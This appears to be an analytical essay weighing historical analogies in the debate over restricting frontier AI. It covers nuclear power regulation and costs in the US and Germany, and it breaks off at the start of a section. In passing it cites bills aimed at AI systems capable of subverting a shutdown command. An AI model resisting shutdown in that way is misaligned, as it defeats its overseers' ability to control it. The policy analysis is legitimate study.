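# Would limits on AI won by elite lobbying look like a mistake in hindsight? The historical analogies and the evidence behind them

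## The claim that limits on AI will be regretted, and the comparisons behind it

The dispute over limits on artificial intelligence (AI) is partly about history. Opponents of limits point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Many countries restricted both, and many people now think that was a mistake. Opponents expect limits on AI to be seen the same way, especially if a small, well-connected group obtains them by persuading officials. Supporters of limits cite other histories, such as the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and dangers that governments recognised too late.

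In this debate, a "restriction" is any rule, ban, funding cut or agreed pause that slows or stops the development or use of a technology. A moratorium is a restriction announced as temporary. Some restrictions exist only de facto, when officials stop granting approvals that no law forbids.

### What a limit on AI would restrict

In practice, restricting "the growth of intelligence" would mean limiting the training, release or automated development of frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

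Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised computer chips. Legislators can restrict the training itself, or the chips and buildings it needs. Senator Sanders's office has announced a US bill of the direct kind, which would pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that humanity cannot fully control. Its main target is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental work. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office, an agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. People who tried to get round the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the office likens to the existing penalties for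 unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Another proposal, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes after the buildings. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed an AI safety law, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data…*

A limit on release or use does not restrict training. One example is the "AI Kill Switch Act" from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous, and would require the firms to build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

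The newest target for limits is the automation of AI development. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that engineers at some frontier laboratories say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next generation. If better systems speed up the development of still better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could become very fast. A limit would cap how much of this work a developer may hand to its own models. None of the older technologies in this debate offers a close parallel, because reactors and seeds do not develop their own successors. A delay could therefore forgo more benefits than past delays did, but a danger could also grow faster than past dangers.

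### Elite lobbying and protest

In elite lobbying, a small group with money, expertise or access tries to change policy by persuading officials directly, whereas mass protest and voting depend on large numbers of people. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a clear case of elite lobbying. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the non-profit organisation ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in parliament. The law firm adds that private members' bills very rarely become law, so the bill is better evidence of how elite lobbying works than of how much it can achieve.

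In practice, elite lobbying and public campaigning overlap. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for past campaigns that might hold lessons for AI protesters, and counted campaign groups' public advocacy as protest, along with street demonstrations. Harrison also thought that experts advising governments on ozone-damaging chemicals had benefited from the public campaigns. AI companies lobby too, with money, expertise and access of their own, and both sides used such resources in 2026, when well-funded campaigns opposed calls to pace AI development.

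### The argument and its mirror image

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. Small, influential groups won restrictions on past technologies, and people now judge those restrictions to have been mistakes.
2. The limits on AI that such groups might win resemble those restrictions.
3. So people will come to regret the limits on AI as well.

This argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for a new one. If eight out of ten comparable restrictions now looked like mistakes, the estimated chance of regretting the next one would be around 80 per cent, before anyone had examined AI itself. Writers who use the argument seldom give such a count, and usually name one or two cases instead.

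The opposite argument also reasons from past cases. People now judge some restrictions wise and wish that governments had restricted certain other dangers sooner. According to this argument, AI resembles those cases, so governments should restrict it. The first argument relies on false alarms, which are restrictions of something that would not have done the feared harm, while this one relies on missed dangers, which are harms that occurred because a restriction was absent, weak or late. Both sets of examples can be accurate. The two sides disagree about which set AI belongs in, and adding examples to either would not settle that.

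The first premise also contains a claim about who won the restrictions. If restrictions turn out badly no matter who wins them, the argument is simply one against restriction, and elite lobbying is irrelevant. To show that lobbying matters, a critic would have to show that restrictions with broad public backing have fared better. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are awkward examples for this, because large popular movements opposed both.

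Regretting a limit is also different from having been wrong to impose it. A restriction that prevents a disaster removes the best evidence that the disaster was coming, so later generations may resent the sacrifices it required even though it protected them. People can also stay proud of a rule that did nothing.

### Horn and Miller on small groups with grand plans

The idea that small groups are judged harshly in hindsight came up in October 2023, in the comments on Harrison's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who favours a pause in AI development, granted that many of the protesters in Harrison's cases had been wrong. He more or less supports nuclear power, genetically modified crops and geoengineering (deliberate intervention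 in the climate), but thought that AI campaigners could still learn tactics from movements with bad goals. Another reader wrote that the world would be much better if effective altruists influenced more policy decisions.

Ulrik Horn, who has worked in the energy industry, found this worrying. Horn liked the movement for its small, well-understood interventions and saw a risk of hubris in larger ambitions. Horn wrote that people who help those clearly in need within a limited scope tend to be judged less harshly in hindsight, whereas small groups with grand ideas of revolutionising the world "often seem to end up as history's antagonists".

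Miller agreed, and said this described the AI industry, whose promoters promise that their systems will solve climate change and ageing and eliminate the need to work, and take enormous risks on everybody else's behalf to pursue these goals. Miller described the aim of pause advocates as small and targeted, since they want to shut down a handful of companies with a few thousand researchers in a few cities. Horn agreed, and apologised for having posted a reply under the wrong person's comment.

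Horn's remark was aimed at effective altruists who wanted more influence over policy in general, not at limits on AI, and neither Horn nor Miller backed the generalisation with cases. Miller's half of it is also open to challenge, because a pause is small if measured by the researchers it would stop but very large if measured by the people who would go without whatever those researchers might have built. Still, the reply weakens the simple version of the claim. If sweeping plans made by small groups end badly, that applies to the developers at least as much as to those who lobby against them. Sanders has made the same argument in Congress, saying that the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

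### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the early internet

Winter and Bullock make the most careful use of history among the recent contributors, partly because they draw conflicting lessons from it. They begin with the case against regulation, writing that calls to head off speculative AI risks loosely resemble the old calls to regulate nuclear energy, which "arguably" had disastrous consequences. They estimate that air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. The essay gives no calculation for that figure, which depends on what would have happened without the restrictions.

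They then turn to nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them, however well the objections to over-regulating nuclear power plants have aged. They argue that people who think AI needs no new law usually assume, at least tacitly, that AI will not become very powerful. If it becomes as important to armies as fission was, some government control is close to certain, and the only question is whether officials will exercise it competently. This seems to me the most important point in the nuclear comparison.

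Readers can draw different comparisons from the same nuclear history. Those who expect AI to remain an ordinary industrial product will compare it with power plants, while those who expect it to have military importance will compare it with bombs.

Winter and Bullock's remaining examples concern timing. They think the US government's decision to largely leave the early internet alone looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. This failure differs from the nuclear one. Legislators regulated the wrong machine, and the technology developed outside the law's reach. The example counts against writing detailed rules early, but it doesn't show a restriction holding back a valuable technology for decades.

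They also compare Europe's technology industry unfavourably with that of the United States. Such comparisons depend on the measure used. A commenter on the forum essay *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* compared growth in total output from 2000 to 2022, which was about 55 per cent in the United States and 35 per cent in the European Union. The population grew by about 20 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in Europe, and adjusting for that difference lowers the American figure to 36 per cent. The commenter later admitted to having perhaps rushed the point, and the calculation does not cover the technology industries specifically.

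Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Their reasoning rests on option value, the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. They argue for waiting because rules are hard to remove once in place. But capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger before it starts building them will probably be too late. They oppose a treaty against frontier AI and a moratorium on data centres. Their rule of thumb is that new technologies have usually, though not always, done more good than harm in the long run.

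### Electricity in 1880

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Pause advocates often say they support technology in general and make an exception only for AI. The writer replies that this exception would end up covering most technological progress. In simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more. AI would then drive most innovation and most gains in living standards, so a pause would block nearly all growth, much as a pause on electricity would have blocked the many inventions that came to depend on it.

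Commenters raised two objections. The first was that electricity never threatened to kill everyone, and that people should accept lower growth if it notably reduces the risk that AI will. The second was that limits would sacrifice less growth than claimed. One commenter expected growth above 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, as firms adapted existing systems to robots and other uses. The writer was very sceptical of that forecast.

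The comparison is also weak as history, because nobody paused electricity in 1880 and so there is no restriction for anyone to regret. It is a thought experiment about what would have been lost in a pause, and its force comes from the growth model. Electricity was regulated, though, and *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) draws lessons for governing AI from that early regulation. Clarke and Cooke acknowledged that neither of them has a background in history, and Clarke thought the piece more likely than not to contain an important error. Harrison doubts that electricity is the right reference class. Individual inventors did much of the early work on it, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China, and the forces behind a technology affect how easily anyone can restrain it.

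The same forum writer also used the older example of farming. Agriculture would have looked like the end of the world to a hunter-gatherer band, and for many such cultures it was, yet most people today are glad of it. A commenter replied that the first farmers expected their own children to eat the bread, and would probably have refused to farm if they had foreseen being invaded and replaced. The reply bears on every judgment made in hindsight, because the people who judge a change are those who came out of it, and those who lost by it are left out.

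### Covid, Y2K and a list of panics

In September 2026 several commentators drew comparisons with the Covid-19 pandemic. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes the most developed case. Lind argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with the threats from AI. Lind is sceptical of both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new AI law, because both treat AI as one technology rather than a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields. This argument does not depend on the comparison with Covid. It is weakest against the bills on superintelligence, because they concern the general models themselves rather than any particular use of them.

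Others cite the pandemic more bluntly. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), Gary Bauer accuses Democratic governors of using the virus as an excuse for lockdowns and suspects a similar election-year motive behind the alarm over AI. He also asks readers to imagine that American scientists had refused to work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War while Germany pursued one. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) says AI regulation benefits elites and not the public. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* counts the pandemic among the failures of the "expert class" that now wants to supervise AI.

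Lockdowns restricted people's movements and businesses, and governments imposed them in an emergency, so they are weak evidence about how a small lobby comes to restrict a technology. They might show how officials behave when frightened, but even on that the evidence is mixed. Winter and Bullock cite the same pandemic as a missed danger: in early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed Covid as less prevalent than influenza, because people are bad at grasping exponential growth. Y2K, the fault in how older computers stored dates, is no easier to use as a comparison. It led to no restrictions on computers, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because programmers had spent years on repairs or because the danger was small.

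*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest version of the claim. It presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet, which now holds eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Failed predictions like these are a reason to be wary of the next one, but they are examples of regretted restrictions only if somebody imposed restrictions because of them. The list also leaves out warnings that came true, so it can't show how often such warnings prove wrong.

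### The nuclear comparison as a slogan

In *Ulrik Horn's Quick takes*, a note on the same forum, Horn also criticized prominent effective altruists for going on podcasts and blaming the high price of nuclear power on over-regulation. Horn considered this misguided at best, and advised speakers who wanted an example of over-regulation to choose a less controversial one or drop the analogy. Johannes Ackva, a climate researcher, partly agreed. Ackva thought effective altruists were reflexively enthusiastic about nuclear power, but also saw strong evidence that over-regulation had raised costs significantly and that anti-nuclear activists had sought this deliberately. Ackva added that with only about 30 countries to compare and many possible causes, the evidence will always fit more than one explanation.

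Horn later complained again, about the argument that nuclear power "got over-regulated and basically died" and that AI should not be treated the same way. Horn, who supports nuclear power, called this a misleading simplification and recommended a podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *Why aren't we relying on nuclear power?* (2025), as a corrective. Another forum member objected that over-regulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive. Horn conceded not knowing how much each setback had mattered and deferred to people who had studied it.

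Horn then wrote out what would have to happen for AI to follow the nuclear path. Governments would keep changing the rules, and the changes would halt large training runs midway. AI would not become competitive with human workers. When governments later lifted the rules, the industry would not recover, because the skilled people had left and nobody remembered how to build large models cheaply. Horn found the last steps hard to believe, since nuclear construction depends much more on its own past than AI or medicine does. Horn suggested slow vaccine development as a better example of rules holding progress back. Anyone who accepts the nuclear comparison can say which of these steps they expect, or describe another route to the same outcome.

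### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Scholars of AI governance use nuclear history quite differently from podcast guests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports. The review includes works that deal mainly with AI risks or governance, engage in some depth with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

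The works fall into four areas. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission in 1938, when scientists and statesmen tried to control a weapon that did not yet exist or had only just appeared. Some deal with strategy between rival powers. Others deal with international bodies, often taking the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model and then explaining why it would not transfer well to software. A newer group, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic, looks at safety regulation within one country and mostly treats the rules for nuclear plants as something to learn from. One proposal borrows the principle that a developer must show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold.

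The lesson that governments regulated nuclear power too heavily is common in public argument, but it does not appear in Hatz's review of 43 scholarly works. Its absence does not show that the lesson is false. Hatz was looking for writers with proposals for governing AI, who have more reason to study how nuclear controls work than to ask whether society would have done better with fewer of them. The sample would not normally include an economist who studies energy costs.

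Hatz's central finding is that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ greatly. It supplies concepts such as deterrence. It also offers examples of what fails, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that collapsed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made equally bold ones. Hatz notes that these uses require only some similarity between the two fields, whereas copying a policy from one to the other would require close similarity. A forecast that people will regret limits on AI as they regret limits on nuclear power also requires close similarity, because it assumes that the result in one field will recur in the other. Most of the reviewed authors deny that the two are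 that similar. Several add that history has no control group and that the nuclear age is only one case.

### Four questions for every case

A historical comparison can fail in four ways. The technology may not have been restricted, lobbying may not have caused the restriction, the restriction may not have done net harm, or it may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

Electricity in 1880, the population forecasts and Y2K are not useful comparisons because none of them involved restricting a technology. Other cases are harder to judge because a technology may stall for lack of customers or money even when there are rules against it, and because a technology can be blocked in practice without a law.

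Causation needs a counterfactual about the lobbying itself. The quantity to estimate is the probability of the restriction with the lobbying minus its probability without:

influence = P(restriction | lobbying) − P(restriction | no lobbying)

Harrison at first measured the influence of protests as 100 per cent minus the chance that the restriction would have happened without them. A reader pointed out that this formula overstated the protests' influence because it assumed they had made the restriction certain, and Harrison changed it. Anyone who sees a law follow lobbying and gives the lobby all the credit or blame makes the same error.

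A restriction's net harm is the harm it caused minus the harm it prevented, and this total depends on what people used instead. Restricting a nuclear reactor leads to more deaths if coal replaces it than if wind does. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, which compare places or times that an outside event made different, as if a researcher had assigned the difference. Where no natural experiment exists, an estimate is only as good as its account of what would have happened without the restriction.

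The last question is about the decision rather than its result. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, makes past regulators look foolish or prescient when they were neither. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what was known at the time, has a similar effect. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. According to one study in Hatz's review, this effort had limited or ambiguous success at best. Whether Szilárd was right to try depends on what a physicist could have known then about the chance of a bomb and about who else was working on one.

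## Why nuclear power stopped growing

The nuclear comparison assumes that activists and regulators stopped a technology that would otherwise have kept growing. American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978 and abandoned more than half of those they had already ordered, while German governments closed reactors that were still running. The two cases need separate explanations because companies made the decision in the United States and politicians made it in Germany.

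### Boom and licensing in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commission tried to protect the public without imposing rules so heavy that they would hold back the industry, according to the *History* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work.

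For a few years the industry grew very fast, partly because manufacturers sold at a loss. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. An official NRC history records that utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they ordered. Designs grew to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had experience running units much above 200.

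Licensing slowed as the caseload grew. Between 1965 and 1970 the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

The staff also faced unanswered safety questions. A large core gives off so much heat after shutdown that a meltdown might break through the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in. Safety therefore came to depend on emergency cooling. When researchers in Idaho tested a small model of such a system in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. The commission still tried to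 keep the result from the public, and even from the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy.

Protest came early too. According to the NRC's history, citizens played a vital part in ending two projects in 1963 and 1964, one in the middle of New York City and the other close to the San Andreas fault in California. Neither site looks like a great loss now, and the boom in orders came after both protests. A 1971 ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had wider effects. A federal appeals court decided that the commission had to assess a plant's environmental effects for itself before licensing it, which gave opponents more to contest at each hearing.

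Congress then separated the two jobs by creating a new agency with no duty to promote reactors. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the agency opened on 19 January 1975 (NRC, 2025).

### The radiation rule

Critics of nuclear regulation often cite the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Behind it is the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

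added risk = k × dose

Researchers estimate the constant k mostly from people who received much higher doses than a power plant's neighbours do, such as survivors of the atomic bombings. In this model, every dose carries some risk, and 10,000 people who each receive 0.01 rem (the rem is an older unit of radiation dose) would have the same expected number of extra cancers as 100 people who each receive 1 rem.

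ALARA is open-ended because of the model. In 1961, US regulators adopted a fixed limit, an average of 0.17 rem a year for large groups of the public. Under a fixed limit, an operator can stop reducing exposures once they are below it, but under ALARA the operator must keep reducing them as long as the cost is reasonable. Critics argue that whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its rivals, operators can afford more protection, so regulators can call the added cost reasonable and demand that protection until the price advantage is gone.

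This account of how costs could ratchet upwards is coherent, but the main cost studies do not isolate the rule's share of the increase. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), a sympathetic pseudonymous writer on the discussion site LessWrong, calls ALARA the poster child of over-regulation but suspects that local interference with construction did more damage, since a builder can at least plan around a predictable standard.

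### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC calls it the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power and acknowledges that stricter rules and closer oversight followed. Reactors then under construction took far longer to finish. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200.

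The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island counts against a claim the blogger Scott Alexander made in 2023, when summing up a debate about pausing AI. Alexander wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created, because the agency had kept anyone from building a nuclear plant between 1975 and 2023. He was illustrating a more general point, that regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones. People who think AI might destroy the world could find that trade acceptable.

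Both halves of the factual claim are wrong as written. Three Mile Island melted down four years after the NRC opened. The first half is defensible if "major" covers only accidents that kill members of the public, but that reading is strained given the NRC's own description of the accident. The second half confuses starting reactors with finishing them. Utilities completed dozens of reactors under the NRC, many in the 1980s, and Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* notes that Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee began operating in 2016, 43 years after work on it started. It would be accurate to say that American companies have started building very few reactors since 1979 and have had no accident as bad as Three Mile Island since then. That is still compatible with Alexander's view of regulators, but it doesn't show whether the NRC was the reason for the lack of new reactors.

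Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, doubt that the 1979 accident was the main cause of the decline, because 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. The accident can't have caused those earlier cancellations, but regulation could have, since the slower licensing, the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the early protests also came before 1979. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in a working paper, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. They start from the official goal of 1,000 American plants by the year 2000, which is a doubtful guide to what would have happened without the accident, given how many orders utilities had already cancelled.

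The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the clearest American case of opponents stopping a reactor. Its owner finished building it but never opened it for commercial use. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required plans for evacuating the area around a plant. In 1983 the county government concluded that no plan could work on a crowded island and refused to take part in one, and New York State supported the county. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham is good evidence that local residents and elected officials could stop a plant that the federal regulator had approved, but one plant cannot explain why utilities across the country stopped ordering reactors.

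### Demand, interest rates and gas

Slower growth in electricity demand is the strongest rival explanation. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, US consumption grew by around 7 per cent a year, and utilities ordered plants expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, it fell to around 3 per cent. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman track the resulting spare capacity using the reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent. The national margin reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. Companies with that much spare capacity had little reason to finish expensive plants, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

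France had the same problem without an accident like Three Mile Island. Its reactors ran at an average of 61 per cent of capacity in 1988, which transhumanist_atom_understander considers enough to explain why the country stopped building more.

Borrowing also became very expensive, with US interest rates peaking at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. High rates and long delays make each other worse. Suppose a utility borrows everything it spends and spends the same sum at the end of each year of construction. If the plant would cost C without interest, takes T years to build and the interest rate is r, the bill on completion is:

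C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (r × T)

At 5 per cent interest, stretching construction from 6 years to 12 raises the total cost of a plant from 1.13 to 1.33 times its cost before interest. At 10 per cent, the same delay raises it from 1.29 to 1.78 times, which is more than two and a half times as large an increase. If new safety rules caused the delay and the central bank caused the high rate, there is no natural way to divide the extra cost between them. Much of the argument about whether regulation or economics stopped nuclear power's growth assumes that there is.

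Koomey adds two problems within the industry. Builders started many reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, so any later change, whoever asked for it, could mean tearing out finished work. A 1978 federal law also opened the way for independent power producers, whose investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

Cheap natural gas mattered more in later decades. In 1970 a nuclear executive could still expect gas to run out. By the 2000s there was talk of a nuclear renaissance, and Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle the expected wave of applications, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP 2026). The NRC licensed fourteen new reactors, but companies built two. The shale boom had made gas cheap, and electricity demand stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. transhumanist_atom_understander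 thinks the stalled demand did more harm than cheap gas. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, though its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today lists low gas prices and weak demand growth among the reasons to expect more closures nationwide.

During the nuclear renaissance, the regulator approved the reactors and companies still didn't build them, so a refusal to issue licences was not the obstacle. Regulation may have contributed indirectly, by making the approved designs expensive or by leaving the country short of people who knew how to build them.

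### Dividing up the rise in cost

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed attempt to divide the American cost increase among its causes, in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Across 107 US plants, they found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper with experience. To check whether the average hid some improvement, they looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. In three of the four, the first plant built was the cheapest.

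They then took one type of reactor, whose basic design did not change between 1976 and 1987, split its cost into 61 accounts, and calculated each account's share of the total increase. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72 per cent of the rise. The breakdown shows where costs rose but not why, and safety rules could be behind much of the increase. The compilers of the government database that supplied the figures blamed a combination of new rules, rushed reactions to them, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers.

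To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one structure, the containment building. For each material in it, the direct cost per watt is:

(V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

Here V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's electrical output, f the material's share of the volume, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that one worker installs in an hour. The researchers measured how much each variable added to the cost between 1976 and 2017. They then used engineering knowledge to assign the changes to broader causes, and checked their choices against patents and journal articles.

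The building's cost more than doubled. Research and development accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the rise, mainly through a redesign that made the steel shell five times as thick. Direct interference from safety inspection and quality control accounted for another 30 per cent or so. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from "worsening despite doing", meaning a fall in productivity that no rule had directly required. In one survey, workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left them without tools and materials or let crews from different trades get in one another's way.

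The 30 per cent for safety interference is the closest we have to a measured share for regulation, but it covers only the direct cost of a building that made up 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out any effect of safety rules on the redesign or on morale, which the researchers could not separate. Productivity fell most steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the new rules had effects beyond direct interference. I would treat the 30 per cent as a sign that regulation was a substantial cause among several, and would not apply it to the whole plant.

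Comparing countries can also help identify the cause. If reactors become more expensive everywhere, the cause is probably the technology, but if costs rise in only some countries, it is probably how those countries build them. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built in the world. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. A summary with the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three researchers worked, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose much less steeply in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors.

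Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, attacked this on several grounds:

- Overnight costs hide the expense of delay, which is a large part of what went wrong.
- The French figures came from an official audit that had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. With those and the full interest included, the French programme cost €106 billion rather than €73 billion.
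- The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them.
- Leaving aside the small demonstration plants of the 1950s and 1960s, costs rose in almost every country in the sample.

The critics also complained that nobody could check the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the figures for download. In a rejoinder, *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) accused their critics of confusing the trend in what reactors actually cost with the gap between a builder's estimate and the final bill. That is a fair defence of their method, but it doesn't help much with South Korea, on which the optimistic reading depends. The narrower finding that survives the exchange is that costs rose in most countries, and by far the most in the United States.

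Newer research adds China as a second country where construction costs fell. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. In a talk titled *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu said the team collected final costs for Chinese projects from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, removed interest at an assumed 3.5 per cent and converted everything to 2020 prices. Liu said independently audited figures are "basically impossible" to get in any country.

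Liu attributes the fall in costs mainly to Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers. Plants cost less when a higher share of their parts and labour was domestic. Reactor size made little difference, and experience with a design had only a limited effect. The team also credits stable rules, guaranteed electricity prices and cheap state loans. Liu said that in the United States the rules kept changing during construction, so builders had to remove and redo finished work. US costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident and rose faster after it.

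China had safety rules too, and after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan it adopted more advanced designs that were initially more expensive. Together with the American evidence, this suggests that changing the rules partway through a project does more harm than strict rules that stay the same. The comparison does not rule out that activists contributed to the American slowdown, because Chinese opponents of a plant have far less access to courts, local vetoes and elections than American opponents had.

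### How Germany closed its reactors

None of these cost studies explains what happened in Germany, where the reactors already existed. From 1961 onwards, 37 reactors supplied up to 30 per cent of the country's electricity (Thurau 2026, *Germany won’t return to nuclear power, chancellor says*). Opposition grew alongside them and came to involve hundreds of thousands of people. Its symbol was the village of Gorleben, where the government of Lower Saxony wanted to bury radioactive waste in a repository that was never built.

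The protest movement also helped give rise to the Greens, who entered the federal government in 1998 as junior partners of the Social Democrats. The new government negotiated a gradual withdrawal from nuclear power with the companies that ran the reactors. The two sides settled the plan on 11 June 2001, and parliament put it into law the following year, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat. "Nieodwracalna"* (2026). This first decision, which accounts that begin with Fukushima leave out, was not a response to any recent accident.

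Elites then lobbied in the other direction. In 2010 the big utilities campaigned to keep reactors running longer, and forty executives and other prominent people signed a public appeal supporting them. Angela Merkel's centre-right government granted the extension that autumn. About half a year later, after the Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and had the oldest reactors switched off.

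The moratorium became permanent that summer. According to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*, an amendment to the nuclear law closed eight reactors in August 2011, three more shut at the end of 2021, and the last three closed in April 2023. The last three had been due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them open for a few more months when energy prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then those three plants produced only about 5 per cent of Germany's electricity (Zimová 2026, *German chancellor*).

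The premise that opponents stopped nuclear power holds much better for Germany than for the United States. The 2002 law would probably not have passed without the protest movement and the party that grew out of it. The 2011 decision also depended on Fukushima, since a government that favoured nuclear power reversed itself within days of the accident. But France and China kept their reactors after Fukushima, which suggests that decades of opposition in Germany determined how its government reacted. That opposition was a mass movement working through elections, though, and the small group with money and access lost.

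### Second thoughts in office

Many of those now in power regret these histories, and several said so in 2025 and 2026. Each had an immediate reason.

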